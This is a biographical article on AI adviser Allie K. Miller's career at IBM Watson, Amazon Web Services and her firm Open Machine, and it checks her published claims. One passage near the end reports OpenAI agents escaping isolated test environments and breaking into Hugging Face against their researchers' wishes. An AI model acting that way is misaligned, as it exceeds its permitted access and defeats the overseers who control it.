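# Allie K. Miller: a career from IBM Watson and Amazon to independent AI adviser

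## Education, early jobs and product work at IBM Watson

Allie K. Miller is an American adviser, speaker and investor who works with companies on their use of artificial intelligence (AI). She graduated from Dartmouth College in 2010, worked in marketing and at a health technology startup, and earned an MBA from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania in 2017. After an internship in 2016, she became a product manager at IBM Watson, IBM's AI business, and stayed until 2019. She then ran machine learning business for startups and venture capital at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm. According to Wharton Magazine (2025), she began working independently in 2022, and she is now chief executive of an advisory firm, Open Machine.

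Most published accounts of Miller's early career are promotional biographies from speaker agencies and event organisers, and they often repeat the same sentences. A handful of older documents, several in her own words, make it possible to check those biographies.

### The job and the product

A product manager decides what a product should do, who it is for and which features come first, then keeps engineers, designers and customers working toward the same goal. Product managers seldom write the code, and the engineers usually report to someone else. IBM called them "offering managers", so Miller's titles vary slightly between sources.

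Much of her work at IBM concerned computer vision, software that identifies what is in an image or video. *What is image recognition?*, Mucci's explainer on IBM's website, lists finding product defects and helping doctors spot anomalies as typical uses. Programmers give the software labelled photographs rather than a written description of a defect, and it adjusts its internal settings until its output matches the labels. Developers call the result a model.

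Multimodal AI handles more than one kind of input together. An insurer, for instance, might want software that checks whether a customer's description of an accident matches the photograph of the car. A company that sells separate services for text and images does not yet have a multimodal system, because nothing combines them. This difference matters for one of the claims about Miller's record.

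IBM Watson began as a single machine that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then gave the name to a commercial business, whose first announced application, in 2013, was helping with decisions about lung cancer treatment. By 2016 IBM was also selling Watson as a set of separate cloud services, which developers could rent to build chatbots or label pictures without training a model from scratch. Because the original machine worked on text, the image services shared very little of its technology.

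### Dartmouth, advertising and a light sensor

Miller studied cognitive science, which draws on psychology, linguistics and computer science to explain how minds work. In Dartmouth's *Alumni Stories* (2019), she credited the major, and a "multi-year independent study" within it, with getting her where she was. She wrote that the program had seven students and that she did not recall anyone using the terms "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". She valued the mix of technical and non-technical training, from logical thought to behavioral psychology and linguistics.

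The biography on Allie K. Miller's website, *Artificial Intelligence Business Leader and International Speaker in New York City, NY*, now describes the independent study more specifically, saying she was "coding a three-year ML study" (machine learning) at Dartmouth. Both descriptions can be true, since plenty of statistical work from those years would count as machine learning today, whatever it was called then. But the label seems to have been applied later, and neither account explains what the study was about.

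In 2025, Miller claimed a longer history in AI, telling an American Institute of Architects audience that she had been in the field for 20 years (AIA, 2025). That would put her start in 2005, a year before members of Dartmouth's class of 2010 would ordinarily have started college. Her earliest AI job documented in a dated source is the IBM internship.

Miller's first career was in marketing. According to *Marketing AI Profile*, posted by the content software company MarketMuse in 2019 while she was at IBM, she led campaigns for travel, entertainment, health and financial clients, including Carnival Cruise Lines and the CDC, the US public health agency. The profile does not name her employer. Champions Speakers, a British speaker agency, says she worked as a strategist for startups and Fortune 500 companies from 2007, when she was an undergraduate.

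She also entered advertising contests. *Class Note 2010*, an undated Dartmouth Alumni Magazine item that seems to be from the winter of 2013–14, reported that she had won a national competition for the toy company Hasbro and that her commercial had run on national television. A couple of years later, by which time she had won two such contests, she described both in *A Wharton Student With a Rock-and-Roll Approach*, an interview on the blog of the admissions consultancy Accepted. She said that each time she had been home alone, seen the posting, thought it sounded fun and got to work. She liked that the contests called for creative answers to analytical business problems.

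According to the same class note, she was "freelancing on the side" for a startup in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that had made a personal sun-exposure tracker. The startup was GoodLux Technology, and its tracker, SunSprite, was a small solar-powered device that clipped onto a shirt or jacket and sent its readings to a phone app (I Advance Senior Care, *Tracking the benefits of sunlight*). It had separate sensors for visible and ultraviolet light, so that wearers could get enough brightness to help their mood and sleep without too much skin-damaging ultraviolet. When the crowdfunding campaign launched in February 2014, early buyers paid $99 against a planned price of $149, with delivery promised for June (MacRumors, 2014).

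Miller became GoodLux's head of product. The Motivational Speakers Agency dates that post to 2013, but according to a class note she was freelancing around the end of that year. Most likely, the freelance work turned into the job. She probably did not hold it long, since the Wharton class of 2017 started in 2015. MarketMuse called the company "Harvard-based" and credited her with managing "explosive user growth", but gave no user numbers. The Harvard connection was through the founders. Harvard Medical School identified two of them, Jacqueline Olds and Richard Schwartz, as associate clinical professors of psychiatry at Boston-area hospitals. Champions Speakers goes further and describes an app that tracks light "to treat depression", but SunSprite only measured light, and any benefit came from the wearer going outside.

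This was still useful preparation for product management. A small company selling a sensor and an app with a health claim has to decide what the device should measure, what the app should show and whom to sell it to, and the head of product makes those decisions.

### Wharton and the route to IBM

Miller described her internship twice while she was a student, and in neither account was she aiming for AI from the start. In a first-person piece that Wharton posted in January 2017, she wrote that she had arrived with "only a vague idea of my career goals", meaning that she did not want to go into finance. She took at least three online assessments of her strengths and personality, thought about which companies and people inspired her, and narrowed her list to eight companies. Second-year students told her how to approach those companies. An executive coach, free to students, helped her work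 out what motivated her, and the school's careers office supplied past interview questions and salary ranges. She ended up with what she called the "dream internship I never knew I wanted", a summer in AI and robotics in Austin, Texas.

Miller discussed the internship in an interview with Accepted that summer, 2016. Her title was "Offering Manager Intern", and she split her time between Boston and Austin. She had not found the post on Wharton's job board. The student technology club had put her in a mock interview group, and the other members went to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the clothing rental company Rent the Runway, mostly as product managers. She described herself as "beefing up my artificial intelligence muscles".

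Together, the two accounts suggest that Miller was a business student who wanted a product job at a technology company and found one in AI. She did not come to the field as a researcher, and did not claim to at the time. She had learned some of the background at Dartmouth, and had practised working out what customers wanted in marketing and at GoodLux.

Wharton Magazine lists Miller as a 2017 graduate, which confirms her MBA. A claim about her AI work at the university is harder to confirm. Champions Speakers credits her with establishing "the Penn initiative to study AI's role in business and operations", and AI Speakers Agency's *Allie Miller* makes the same claim in nearly the same words. Neither gives a date, a member or anything the initiative produced. It cannot be the university's current Penn AI, which Penn launched in 2025. Miller mentioned no initiative in either account she gave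 as a student, and when Accepted asked about her extracurricular activities, she talked about singing and songwriting. This is weak evidence against the claim, because one piece was about recruiting and the other predates her second year. A student group she started in 2016 or 2017 would fit all of these accounts, but no university source confirms one.

According to MarketMuse, Miller holds a Certificate of General Management from the Summer Institute for General Management at Stanford's business school. Her website lists only her Dartmouth and Wharton degrees. PCMA, an association for people who organise business events, described her as "a proud Wharton, Stanford, and Dartmouth alum", without distinguishing the summer certificate from the two degrees.

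### Product management at IBM Watson

Miller was an intern at IBM Watson in the summer of 2016 and a full-time student for the following academic year, so her permanent job there almost certainly began no earlier than mid-2017. Agency biographies commonly give 2016 as the year she started as Lead Product Manager. She held that title in San Francisco by 2019, but there is no record of when she received it. In *Class Note 2010*, in the September–October 2019 issue of Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, she wrote that she had "recently left IBM Watson" for Amazon, which means she was a full-time employee for about two years.

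MarketMuse published the fullest contemporary description of her work, which PCMA also printed. She worked with designers, developers and Fortune 500 customers on IBM's computer vision software, which could recognize faces and other kinds of image, and on a data strategy for multimodal AI. She had also worked on conversational AI, the technology behind chatbots. A conference talk she was due to give in 2019 drew on AI projects with more than 150 clients in nine industries. She had condensed these into eight steps: three for choosing and designing a project, three for carrying it out and testing it, and two for measuring and improving the result. Miller's website describes the clients as "thousands of large-scale and mid-size companies". The larger number may include every customer of the products she worked on, and the smaller one only the companies she dealt with directly.

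IBM's main computer vision product in those years was Watson Visual Recognition. Its ready-made models could identify scenes, objects, faces, colors and food, according to iClarified's *Apple Introduces IBM Watson Services for Core ML*, and customers could also train their own. The service was already running when Miller joined full time. *Building Cognitive Applications with IBM Watson Services* (Elhassouny, Le and colleagues, 2017) had devoted a full volume of an IBM manual to the service by May 2017. Miller was not the only product manager on it. When IBM presented the product at its Think conference in March 2018, the "Lead Offering Manager for Visual Recognition" was Shantenu Agarwal, according to *IBM Think* (2018), a report of the session by the consultancy Perficient. Agarwal and a colleague showed how IBM teams used the product against fraud and in environmental work, such as training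 Watson to inspect images for clean-water projects. How Miller and Agarwal divided the work is unclear.

Businesses could not easily get the custom models elsewhere. Tam's 2018 *IBM Watson Services for Core ML Tutorial* takes programmers through a sample project in which Watson is trained to tell HDMI, Thunderbolt, VGA and USB cables apart. Watson's existing model could recognize tools and plants, but not cables. The user sorts photographs of the cables into four folders, labels each folder with the name of the cable, uploads the folders and presses a button. Training takes only five or ten minutes because it adds the new categories to the existing model.

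Users could also upload a "negative" set of pictures that resemble the categories but belong to none of them. Tam gives the example of a model for spotting iPods, which should be trained with some iTunes gift cards as negatives so that it doesn't confuse the two. If the model has to work in dim light or at odd angles, the training photographs need to include those conditions. The finished model then goes onto an iPhone, where an app can use it to identify the cable the camera is pointing at.

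That last step was new in March 2018, when IBM and Apple linked Watson to Core ML, Apple's tools for running machine learning models on its own devices. Visual Recognition was the first Watson service to work with Core ML, SiliconANGLE (2018) reported. IBM was targeting companies that write apps for their own staff, perhaps for a technician who needs to identify a part on the spot. The revenue from this integration is unknown. IBM and Apple would not discuss their partnership's revenue with Fortune (2018), beyond citing "several billion dollars in customer signings" across the whole partnership.

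The product was meant to let customers use it without understanding how a model learns. Someone at IBM therefore had to decide how much to hide, including how few photographs to accept, what to tell users whose pictures were poor, and whether a model should run in the cloud or on the phone. These are a product manager's decisions, but no published account specifies which of them were Miller's.

### The scrutiny of IBM's face analysis

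A model's dependence on its training pictures became a public problem for IBM when the pictures were of faces. In 2018 the Gender Shades study, which Joy Buolamwini led at the MIT Media Lab, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and compared the results by skin tone and sex. Deb Raji, a researcher who worked with Buolamwini, described IBM's result and its response in a 2020 episode of the Radical AI podcast, *IBM, Microsoft, and Amazon Disavow Facial Recognition Technology*. IBM's system did about 30 percent worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. To make its training data more diverse, IBM used photographs of people from the picture-sharing site Flickr, which Raji called "a huge privacy violation". It then tried to argue that some uses of the technology were worth the risks of others. Around September 2019 it removed facial recognition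 from its public toolkit for developers, and in 2020 it announced that it was leaving the market. Raji, a critic of the technology, welcomed the announcement but thought its timing convenient, since the business had not been very profitable and IBM had already backed away from it.

Miller had left IBM by the time of that announcement, and very probably before the toolkit changed too. Face recognition was among the technologies she worked on, and part of the episode took place during her years at the company. No source links her to building the system that the study tested, to the Flickr collection or to the decision to withdraw. IBM later closed Visual Recognition to new users and scheduled its final shutdown for December 2021, according to Roboflow (2021), which was selling a replacement.

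### Thirty engineers, a first team and a youngest-ever woman

The boldest claims about Miller's time at IBM appear in biographies published after she left. No known IBM document names her and supports these claims, so they rest on her own account, as repeated by agencies and magazines.

WomenTech Network's *100 Executive Women in Tech to Watch in 2025* says that she led a team of 30 engineers "to build IBM's first-ever trained multi ...". The same page still lists the Amazon title she gave up in 2022, which suggests that its text was copied from an older biography. The number is plausible for a product at a company as large as IBM, but "led" may not mean that she managed the engineers, since a product manager can set priorities for people who don't report to her. The 2019 profile described her as working "with" developers and designers and didn't mention a team of 30.

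Descriptions of Miller's multimodal work at IBM have changed over time. In 2019 she was working on a multimodal data strategy. WomenTech Network credits her with building IBM's first trained multimodal system, while her website says she launched "the first multimodal AI team at IBM". Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) repeats the website almost word for word, so it adds no evidence. A strategy, a system and a team are different achievements. "At IBM" could also include the company's research laboratory, where John R. Smith managed a group working on vision, language and speech, according to an interview with him in RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* (2018), a newspaper for a large computer vision conference. Smith's group does not refute the claim, since a team can study all three without combining them in one system. But it makes a company-wide first hard to accept on Miller's word alone, though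 a first for the Watson product business would be easier to believe.

AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2023) called Miller the "youngest ever woman to build an AI product at IBM", in an entry that also placed her Amazon job at IBM. The Motivational Speakers Agency called her the youngest person ever to do so, a much broader claim for which it gave no further evidence. Even the narrower claim is doubtful. Someone who finished college in 2010 would normally have been in her late twenties by 2017, and IBM hires engineers straight out of university. If "build" includes writing the software, a younger woman had very likely done it already. The claim could be right if "build" means managing the product, but confirming that would require IBM's personnel records. Miller's current website does not include the claim.

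Miller received an IBM Manager's Choice Award in 2018, according to Champions Speakers, which doesn't say what it was for. The award is the closest thing to an assessment of her work from inside the company.

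## Machine learning for startups and investors at Amazon Web Services

In 2019, Miller moved from IBM, where she had helped decide what a product should do, to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Her job there was to get startups and their investors to use existing AWS products.

### Why a cloud company courts startups

AWS rents out computing power, storage and software, and charges customers by how much they use. A startup with a handful of users pays very little. If it grows, its bill grows too, and switching providers becomes expensive because its engineers have built the product around AWS's services. Amazon counts Airbnb, Netflix and Uber among the startups that grew on AWS. After those successes, it launched AWS Activate, a program to help other young companies build on its cloud.

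Activate gives startups credits towards their AWS bills. In July 2024, two years after Miller left, AWS doubled the usual credit to $200,000 for startups that had recently raised money. CRN's *AWS' Cloud Credits Blitz To Win AI Startups* quoted an unnamed executive, whose firm works with both AWS and Microsoft, as saying that AWS offers credits because the startup "will scale on AWS' cloud" and then find it hard to switch. Matt Garman, who had just become AWS's chief executive, said another reason was that a financial startup could push a traditional bank towards AWS. Howard Wright, the head of startups, told Fast Company Middle East that AWS hoped startups would "continue to choose AWS as their first stop".

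Most startups never become large customers, so a few very big ones have to justify the expense. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, according to *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent* (Knight, 2026). Anthropic is not a typical customer, because Amazon had invested $4 billion in the company under a deal that made AWS its main cloud provider.

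Venture capital firms matter to AWS because each one owns stakes in many startups and advises their founders. According to AWSInsider's *AWS Courts High-Flying Startups with Extra $100K in Cloud Credits* (2024), AWS e-mailed these investors about the 2024 increase, and the news became public when CNBC obtained a copy. The credit rules also give founders a reason to go to their investors. Under AWS's current terms, a startup without outside backing can apply for up to $5,000 in credits, while one with an ID code from a participating investor or accelerator (a short training program for startups) can apply for up to $200,000.

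### Miller's job

Around the start of 2020, Miller's title was "Head of ML Growth, Startups and Venture Capital". By about May 2021, Amazon called her "global head of machine learning and business development for startups and venture capital" on its website. In April 2022, the technology news site TechInformed described her as global head of "machine learning business development".

TechInformed's version of her title describes the work best. Business development means finding customers and partners and helping them adopt a company's products. Shorter versions of the title can suggest that she ran the technology. *Top ML trends from AWS’s Head of Global Machine Learning* (Wodecki, 2022) gives her full remit in the text, but its headline names a job she did not hold. According to VentureBeat, Bratin Saha was Amazon's general manager of AI and machine learning that year.

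Miller gave the most detailed description of her duties in her LinkedIn profile, which the recruitment site Stackforce copied in *Allie K. Miller*. Her team included former founders and chief technology officers, salespeople, marketers, and solution architects (engineers who help customers design their systems). It advised startups on business matters such as dividing up shares, hiring, and preparing for a sale or stock market listing, and on technical ones such as building a recommendation engine or making a model respond faster. Startups could also get funding from AWS and try products before their release.

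TechInformed reported that Miller's team helped startups raise $100 million and get acquired. A startup that raises more money can spend more on AWS, so free fundraising advice made commercial sense for Amazon, though it meant that founders were taking advice from a supplier.

*About Allie*, the biography on Miller's website, describes the people she advised as "the world's top machine learning researchers, founders, and investors". It names none of them, so the quality of her advice is hard for outsiders to judge.

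Miller also invested her own money during these years. Her contributor page at VentureBeat, *Allie K. Miller, AWS*, calls her an "angel investor and venture capitalist in AI and Web3 startups" (Web3 companies build on blockchains, the technology behind cryptocurrencies). It is unknown whether she invested in any company that her team advised, or what conditions, if any, Amazon set on her investing.

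According to the copied profile, Miller gave more than 100 public talks outside her formal duties and mentored over 20 Amazon employees. She also says that she co-wrote an internal cybersecurity strategy that led to a new employee protection team, and that Jeff Bezos approved the program directly. Amazon has published nothing about that strategy. It did publicise her part in a Deloitte report on women in AI. AWS co-sponsored the report, for which Deloitte interviewed 12 female executives. Miller told Amazon's website that the way into AI had become much wider.

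### The guide to building machine learning on AWS

At AWS, Miller and Emily Webber, a machine learning specialist there, wrote *The Startup's Guide to Building Machine Learning on AWS*, a post introducing founders to SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running machine learning models. The post is undated, but it probably appeared around the start of 2020, because it places SageMaker's launch "just over two years ago" and mentions features from AWS's December 2019 conference.

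SageMaker's main attraction, in their account, was that it separated three jobs that need different amounts of computing power. A programmer writes code and explores data on a small, cheap machine. Training the model may take dozens of powerful machines, but only for a few hours. The finished model runs on a third machine and answers requests from the startup's app. Because AWS bills for each job separately, a startup doesn't have to pay for powerful machines while its programmers write code.

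The walkthrough starts with opening an AWS account and finding SageMaker in the search bar. The reader then creates a "notebook instance", a rented computer running Jupyter, a program for writing code in short blocks and seeing the result of each. Miller and Webber recommend choosing the smallest machine available and upgrading later. The reader must also create a "role", a set of permissions that lets SageMaker use other parts of the account. The machine takes about three minutes to start.

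Next, the reader picks one of more than 250 ready-made examples. The guide suggests one that sorts short texts into categories, using an Amazon algorithm called BlazingText and a public data set drawn from Wikipedia. The reader can run the code block by block or all at once. The code copies the data into Amazon's storage service, and then a command called "fit" trains the model. "Deploy" puts the model online at an address that other software can reach, and "predict" sends it new text to classify. Miller and Webber promise 97 percent accuracy on a data set with the same number of examples in each category. They admit that newer models existed, including Google's BERT.

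The last step is to switch everything off, because AWS keeps charging until the customer does. The guide repeats this warning and links to a script that automates the shutdown.

The guide is a clear and practical first lesson in SageMaker, but it leaves out most of what makes machine learning hard for a startup, such as collecting and labelling its own data or finding out whether a model is good enough for customers to use. It is also marketing, since anyone who finishes it has an AWS account, a working model on Amazon's machines and a link to contact the sales team. The guide doesn't say who wrote which part, but it calls the text example "Emily's personal go-to", which suggests that Webber chose the technical exercise.

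### The April 2022 forecasts

In early April 2022, Miller spoke in New York at ScaleUp:AI, a conference run by the investment firm Insight Partners. She said part of her job was "to have a crystal ball to the future of AI", looking three to five years ahead. She began by saying that AI companies had raised $66.8 billion in 2021, twice as much as the year before, and that the number of new "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion, had risen from 12 to 65.

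Her main forecast was about large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. The best known was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had about ten times as many parameters (adjustable internal settings) as earlier models. She said it was becoming difficult to tell the models' writing from a person's. She expected a new generation to change how people made software and content, and to handle programming languages as well as human ones. She also said startups in this area were the fastest to become unicorns.

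She linked these models to low-code and no-code tools, which let people build software by arranging blocks on a screen. She also expected more use of synthetic data, artificial examples used in place of real ones. For instance, a phone maker can generate pictures of a face in a mask or sunglasses instead of photographing every case.

On security, Miller said that more startups were encrypting data from the start. Some had built businesses around the EU's data protection law, selling tools that record how a company made a model and what data went into it. She also pointed to Gretel.ai, which had raised almost $70 million to make synthetic versions of sensitive records. TechInformed's report mislabels this technique as "neural search", a technology that finds documents by meaning instead of by matching keywords.

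Decentralisation was the least clear part of the talk. Miller expected people to own more of the data from their cars, purchases and health trackers. Companies would then need federated learning, which trains a model on each person's device so that the raw data never leaves it. But she also defined decentralisation as splitting the training of a model across a cluster of machines. A company can do that inside its own data centre with data it controls, so this second meaning is unrelated to who owns the data.

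Her last theme was access. She said that there were three times as many AI job postings as people looking for such jobs, and that companies would have to retrain staff and adopt easier tools.

The forecast about language models has held up very well. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by 2026 AI was writing whole products. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes how thousands of AI agents wrote every line of a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. Her remark about unicorns also looks sound. In a survey of more than 3,400 startup founders and leaders released by Amazon (2026), companies built around AI were reaching billion-dollar valuations in three and a half years, half the time it took before generative AI.

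The prediction was not especially early, though. GPT-3 had been out for almost two years, and programmers had been testing GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code, since 2021. She expected more people to be able to build a machine learning model. Far more people can now build things with AI, but most do it in a way she did not describe, by giving instructions to a model that a large company has already trained. A startup that wanted the text sorter from the 2020 guide could now describe the categories to a chatbot.

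### How large was the business?

Accounts of Miller's career include three claims about the scale of her work at AWS. The most modest, from an alumni profile in Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, is that she was AWS's first AI hire for startups. Amazon's website quoted her in 2021 as saying that her job "didn't exist three years ago", which fits a post created in 2019. This is her own statement, but Amazon chose to publish it. The Penn Today claim is believable if it means that she was the first person hired to specialise in AI within the startup business. AWS had certainly sold machine learning to startups before she arrived, because SageMaker was already on the market.

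According to Miller's website and the copied LinkedIn profile, she built an organisation of nearly 100 people. The range of jobs in the profile makes the number plausible. They may not all have reported to her, since salespeople and solution architects at a large company often have managers in their own departments. She also lists an internal award for hiring and developing staff, which would support the claim, but Amazon has not publicly confirmed the award or the headcount.

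The "multi-billion dollar business" is the hardest claim to interpret. Miller's website says she "launched and built" it. Her LinkedIn profile says more cautiously that she "collaboratively transformed" the startup business, and credits her team and "numerous colleagues at AWS". Neither explains what the billions measure. They could be annual sales of machine learning services to startups, everything those startups spent on AWS, or the value of multi-year contracts, and they might or might not include customers' use of free credits.

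If "multi-billion" means at least $2 billion a year, a team of 100 would have to bring in $20 million per person, which is a lot for new sales. It is easier to believe that a whole group of customers spent that much. More than 280,000 startups were using AWS in 2024, according to Lin, a reporter at BTW Media, and they would have reached $2 billion by spending about $7,000 each. So the figure more likely describes the market that her team served than the sales it generated. Amazon doesn't report AWS's revenue from startups or machine learning separately, and it has never publicly confirmed the claim.

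Her website also describes this organisation as part of a "$100B" cloud provider. AWS only reached that size in 2024, when it took in $25 billion in the first quarter. In 2021, Miller's last full year there, AWS's revenue was about $62 billion.

### When she left

Miller was still speaking for AWS in early April 2022, and a copy of her LinkedIn profile lists the job as ending that July. Other accounts also point to a departure that year. Wharton Magazine dates her independent work from 2022, and Ayesha Khanna's *Allie K. Miller*, a short profile from 2024, says she spent three years at AWS. July 2022 is therefore the best available date for her departure, although it rests on her own profile.

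The same profile lists January 2022 as the month she began advising companies through her own firm, Open Machine, six months before she left Amazon. She may have started on the side, or the month may be wrong. The profile also lists January starts for her jobs at GoodLux and IBM, and January 2016 is too early for IBM, where she was an intern that summer. She probably entered only a year for these jobs, and the software that copied the profile filled in the month. She seems more likely to have entered the months herself for the AWS job, which is listed as March 2019 to July 2022.

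## Open Machine: advising, teaching, investing and public views

Since leaving Amazon, Miller has done much of the same work for large companies that her AWS team did for startups, but without selling a cloud service. Her New York firm, Open Machine, sells advice, talks and training on using AI. The firm is named after her idea of an "Open Machine", which she described in *My 2026 AI predictions*, a newsletter from around the end of 2025, as a system that gives AI the background it needs on a person or company, such as their preferences and documents.

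Open Machine's founding date is uncertain. The January 2022 start date in the profile that Stackforce copied covers only Miller's advisory role. She also lists her angel investing under Open Machine from January 2018, when she was at IBM, so she probably uses the name for all her independent work. The listing for the advisory role ends in October 2025, most likely because she changed her title to chief executive, since she still called herself a "Fortune 500 AI Advisor" in the newsletter.

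Clients can book Miller for 30 or 60 minutes, or hire her for longer work. Companies can also buy the *Enterprise AI Mastery Toolkit*, four modules that she says she uses with all her clients. The modules cover setting goals, checking whether a company is ready for AI and choosing a first use. According to Miller's licensing page, the toolkit includes templates and checklists for writing an AI policy. She has also written more than 700 lines of instructions and code that let Claude score how thoroughly a company uses AI. She describes her help with deployment as planning and training rather than building software for the client.

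### The client list

On her website, Miller names nine clients: Novartis, Samsung, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Coca-Cola, Gap, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Her profile lists 45 "current and previous clients", including Amazon, IBM, Dartmouth and Wharton. That list combines speaking and advising, so a client may have booked only a single talk. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it, though she names both in the profile's introduction as companies she advises. She does not say what she did for either.

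Her speaking is better confirmed by outside sources than her advising. Her website carries praise from Thomson Reuters and SAS for her appearances at their events. Thomson Reuters was pleased with how much research she had done on the company. The insurer MetLife, which is on neither client list, has a page for a conversation about mentorship and experimentation between Miller and its head of technology, Bill Pappas. Consulting contracts are often confidential, so the lack of public detail is not evidence against her advisory work, but it does mean that outsiders cannot judge the results.

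### Courses and the newsletter

Miller's newsletter, *AI with ALLIE*, combines long explanations with product tips and offers for her courses. She describes it as "trusted by 2 million", which is close to her total social media following and probably not the number of subscribers. New subscribers get a free five-day email course on building simple tools with AI.

Her main course for individuals is *The AI-First Academy*, recorded training for non-engineers. Its four tracks run from basic concepts to custom assistants, automated workflows and simple prototypes. The course has grown from just over three hours to 52 chapters, which Miller says take less than six hours and end with a project and a certificate. In late 2025, she offered discounts of up to 55 percent to buyers of two or more places. In 2026, she promoted the course with a free *AI Agent Workshop*, with the investor Mark Cuban as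 guest. She claims "tens of thousands of students from companies like" Amazon, Apple, HP and Delta, who could include people who enrolled on their own as well as staff whose employers paid.

Miller teaches *AI for Business Leaders*, a two-week program for executives, on the course platform Maven. It has 40 recorded modules and three live webinars, and students have given it 4.6 stars across 325 ratings, according to Maven's *Learn directly from Allie K Miller*. One guest speaker is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The same Maven page shows 31,825 subscribers, which is not an enrolment figure because Miller also offers free lessons there.

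In her course *How to Use Generative AI*, Miller teaches what she calls the CRAFT framework. Loyola Marymount University lists the course on its careers site and mentions her "most-used framework" for getting value from AI, which is presumably CRAFT (LMU's *How to Use Generative AI*). Miller doesn't explain on her website what the letters stand for. Other prompt-writing guides use the same acronym, but their steps may differ from hers. She promises to "10x your productivity" with tools that have saved "over 2,000 people hours", but that is about one year's work for one full-time employee and is weak support for a tenfold gain.

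Miller also appears in *Achieve More with GenAI*, alongside Don Allen III, Manuel Sainsily and Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI at work. It covers prompting, automating routine tasks and using AI ethically. This is probably the MasterClass teaching she mentions in her profile.

### Investments and advisory posts

Miller says she invests mostly in very young companies that sell AI products to other businesses. Her profile lists three: Replit, which lets people build software by describing it; Hebbia, whose AI searches and analyses documents; and HyperWrite, a writing assistant. She gives no amounts or dates. She has also invested in several early-stage funds, including Outset Capital.

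Miller lists two advisory boards. She joined the technical board of the investment firm Lytical Ventures in January 2022, six months before she left Amazon, and the scientific board of Thrive Global, Arianna Huffington's workplace wellbeing company, in January 2023. Some biographies say she also advised Pivotal Ventures, which Melinda French Gates founded, but neither her website nor her profile mentions it. This work may have been for a client rather than part of a post.

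### The AI-first company

Miller wants companies to be "AI-first", by which she means using AI in their employees' work (people), their internal operations (process) and the things they sell (product). She told the American Institute of Architects that she drew this framework from early conversations with AI startups that have since raised over a billion dollars.

She gave examples of each at the ScaleUp:AI conference in November 2024, according to Insight Partners' *Integrating AI across people, process, and product* (2025). For people, she described a Morgan Stanley assistant that searches 50,000 internal documents so that wealth managers can answer clients quickly while still handling the relationship themselves. Her process example was Walmart, which uses software to negotiate contracts with vendors. Walmart had hoped to close 20 percent of the deals this way and closed 68 percent, and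 three-quarters of the vendors preferred the software because it was faster. Her product examples were the clothing company Stitch Fix, which cut the time to write product descriptions from two weeks to one minute, and Audi, where one AI proposes wheel designs and another refines them before human designers finish them.

These are good examples of AI doing a well-defined task. They are weaker evidence for using AI everywhere, because a company could copy all four without changing most of its work. Insight Partners' summary includes no failures. The firm was not a neutral source, since it hosted the conference and Miller lists it as a client and co-investor.

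Her advice to the architects in June 2025 was more modest: "Apply AI to the places that make sense." She also told them that some software companies were starting to charge by output instead of by the hour or user. This matters to firms that bill by the hour, because they earn half as much for a drawing if a tool halves the time it takes.

In the longer term, Miller expects an "autonomous enterprise", in which AI runs operations and helps set strategy with very little human involvement. She says this requires AI that can improve itself, make decisions now reserved for executives, and control money and staff. She predicted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would eventually train their own successors.

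### Agents at work

Miller's talk at a Fortune conference in December 2025 was about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal instead of only answering a question. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on the talk in *IBM, AWS veteran says 90% of your employees are stuck* and credited her with "decades of experience" at companies including IBM and AWS, though her own profile lists only about six and a half years at the two combined.

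Miller described four ways of using AI. The first, a "microtasker", handles simple requests, such as making an email more polite. The second is a "companion", and the third is a "delegate", which might spend 40 minutes sorting out an inbox. The fourth, a "teammate", works for a whole group, sitting in on meetings, answering questions and taking action without waiting for a prompt. She said 90 percent of employees were stuck at the first level.

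Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that data backed Miller's ideas, and cited a survey by the software company Cornerstone OnDemand in which 80 percent of employees used AI at work but fewer than half had proper training. The survey supports Miller's concern about training, but it doesn't test the 90 percent figure, because a person with no training may still use AI well.

Miller's method is to give agents a goal and some limits rather than detailed instructions. She sorts the limits into three lists: what the agent should always do, what it must ask about first, and what it must never do. She suggested putting 70 percent of agents' work into low-risk tasks, 20 percent into complex tasks that cross departments, and 10 percent into strategic work that could change how the company is organised.

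The planning document she gives clients adds measures of success and a plan for failure, as she explained in *6 Ways to Work with AI Agents*. She suggests having a chatbot interview the employee until it has 95 percent of what it needs to fill in the document. Writing the document makes staff say what problem they are solving before they choose a tool. She recommends an ordinary automated workflow for a repeated task with known steps, and a short prompt for a quick errand. This advice is sensible and should stop some companies from buying an agent they don't need.

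Miller also expects agents to become customers. If a shopper asks a chatbot for light hiking boots under $150, the chatbot decides which brands the shopper sees. In *AI agents are the new buyers. How can you market to them?*, she therefore told companies to put product details in plain text, keep manuals public and ask several chatbots each month whether they recommend the company's products. She called the list an "educated guess" and admitted that agents were still "a bit expensive, a bit clunky, and a bit unreliable". One of her tips was to remove CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that block automated visitors, from important pages, but she did not discuss the spammers and fraudsters they also keep out.

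For 2026, Miller predicted that AI would start prompting people, whose job would shift to approving or rejecting what it had done. She was right about the products. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that act as round-the-clock assistants, three weeks after Meta released a similar one called Muse (Wright, 2026, *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI*). The prediction was fairly safe, since Miller herself noted that OpenAI already sold an early version of such an agent to customers paying $200 a month.

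An incident that same year showed a weakness in her three lists. OpenAI's agents escaped from isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, against the wishes of the researchers running them. A "never do" list works only if the agent obeys it, so a company also has to withhold the passwords and permissions the agent would need to break the rule. In her newsletters, Miller says much more about writing limits than about enforcing them.

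Another of her predictions has circulated in two versions. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, she said AI would soon work for more than eight hours without interruption. In her newsletter, she predicted that it would complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80 percent reliability, and referred to the research group METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a person. An AI might finish such a task in minutes, so the newsletter's prediction is about how difficult a task AI can complete rather than how long it can keep working.

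### Jobs

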